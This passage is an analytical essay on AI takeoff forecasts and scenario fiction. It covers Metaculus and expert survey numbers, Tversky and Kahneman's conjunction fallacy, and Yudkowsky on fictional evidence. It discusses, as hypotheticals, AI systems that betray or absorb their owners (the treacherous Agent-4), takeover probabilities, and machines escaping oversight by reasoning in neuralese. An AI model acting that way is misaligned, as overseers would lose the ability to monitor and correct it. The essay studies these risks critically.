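Most of these figures don't cover what happens after the threshold, which is where most of the stories begin. A system's time horizon could grow from three hours to a year, and we still wouldn't know whether the system would obey its owners, leave them or absorb them. Both the loyal Safer-4 and the treacherous Agent-4 would probably meet the panel's definition of AGI.

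One exception is a question from the Forecasting Research Institute about how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Experts gave it a 35 percent chance of ranking with electricity, at level eight, and an 11 percent chance of ranking with the rise of humans, at level ten. Superforecasters put the chance of level ten at 8.5 percent. This is probably the closest the panel came to a question about the singularity, but the scale measures only the size of the change, so a paradise and a massacre could both reach level ten.

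Metaculus also asks its forecasters about the world five years after AGI. They give human extinction a 1 percent chance and mind uploading, which most stories of absorption depend on, a 4.5 percent chance. They expect the world economy to be growing by about 7.4 percent a year, enough to double it in a decade, whereas the robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles in about a year.

These numbers are much less trustworthy than the dates. Only 35 people answered the question about growth and 85 the one about uploading, compared with about 1,900 for the date of general AI. The answers are also inconsistent. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, which would mean January 2030, ten months before their date for a general system. Medians from different groups of forecasters need not agree, but this means they don't form a single picture of the future. The extinction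 question is also flawed because nobody would be left to score it if humans died out, so a forecaster who answers "no" can never be marked wrong.

METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how progress and society would change under several hypothetical developments in AI. Surveys like this may eventually provide numerical estimates for the later parts of a takeoff story, but a sample of 18 people is very small.

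### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because whenever the detailed story comes true, the story without the detail does too. But a detail can make the story *seem* more probable, as Tversky and Kahneman showed in a series of experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983).

In the best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students had to say whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

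Participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To remove any reason for that reading, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82 percent still rated the detailed statement higher. When students could choose which statement to bet on, 56 percent made the mistake. Training helped, but 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it.

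In July 1982, 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul took part in a test. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine, although relations could also have broken down for many other reasons.

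*AI 2027* tells its story as a long chain of causes. For example, Chinese spies steal the AI's weights, so the Americans feel they have to hurry, which helps explain why a committee might keep using a machine it distrusts. Each link makes the next more believable but the whole sequence less probable. If a story needs ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At 70 percent per step, the chance is under 3 percent.

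This arithmetic can also mislead. A critic can make almost any event look improbable by dividing the path to it into enough steps, particularly if they forget that success at one step often makes the next more likely. There may also be several routes to the same outcome. If there were ten independent routes to a machine takeover, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 40 percent. The story in *AI 2027* will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, but this is very weak evidence about the chance of a takeover by some other route.

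Tversky and Kahneman also found that asking for counts instead of percentages reduced the error. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fit each description, the share fell to 25 percent. A reader of a takeoff story can try the same thing by imagining 100 futures that start from today and estimating how many include an AI takeover, then how many include one that follows a theft and a committee vote.

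### Fiction as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time he tried to talk about advanced AI, people began by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People treated the films like historical cases, as though a machine war had already happened on another planet and might happen here too. They did this even though nobody believed the films were prophecies.

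A novelist has to choose one course of events and cannot offer a probability distribution, even where an honest forecaster would say "I don't know". Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero has a 30 percent chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20 percent chance of carrying an iron crowbar. The story also has to entertain, and Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, however likely that may be compared with a heroic victory over robots.

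Yudkowsky's other objection is that a question taken from a film starts with a detailed possibility before there is evidence to justify considering it. Asking whether AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, singles out a possibility so detailed that he put it at 100 bits, which would make it one among about 10³⁰. Nearly all the evidence needed to believe it is needed just to justify considering it.

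Even Yudkowsky fell into the habit. In a discussion about whether brain implants would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vinge novel who has advanced technology but does not seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

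The warning applies to events in a story, but a story may also contain an argument, which readers can judge as they would one in an essay. Prime Intellect's conquest of the universe is no evidence that a real machine would do the same. But Williams also argues that a duty to prevent harm grows with the power to prevent it. We should believe this because of the reasoning, and the vivid scenes in Cyberspace add no support.

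### What scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful because they could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. The bounds follow from the same rule that their students broke, because an outcome is at least as probable as any single path to it. Somebody who gives one path to a takeover a 5 percent chance must, to be consistent, give takeovers in general at least 5 percent.

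They also saw some value in precision. A prediction that inflation will be 6 to 9 percent may be more useful than a prediction of 3 to 12 percent, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Similarly, a detailed scenario can be worth writing even if it is improbable, as long as nobody confuses its usefulness with its probability.

A detailed scenario can also expose hidden assumptions. A writer of a general essay can claim that AI will escape human oversight without giving details. Kokotajlo's team had to describe what the overseers would see each month, so they had to decide whether the machines still reasoned in English or had switched to neuralese. Readers can therefore see how much of the plot depends on neuralese. This helps most when authors mark their guesses, as the team did with that one, because readers can then change a guess and work out what follows.

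One coherent path is enough to answer somebody who calls an outcome impossible, provided that every step could happen in the real world. A plot can be consistent without meeting this condition. Prime Intellect's rise, for example, follows logically from the Correlation Effect, which Williams made up. The theft of Agent-2 is a better example of a path that could happen, because "AI 2027" works out how many servers the spies would need and how long the copying would take.

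Scenarios can help people prepare much as a fire drill does, even though nobody knows where a fire will start. This works best when the same precaution is useful in many futures. Better protection for model weights would help against spies in February 2027 as well as a criminal gang in 2029. It works badly when people base all their plans on one course of events, as titotal feared some readers of the *AI 2027* models had done. A second ending gives readers some protection against this, but both endings of *AI 2027* follow the same rapid takeoff. A government that rehearsed only those two would have no practice for a takeoff that lasted twenty years.
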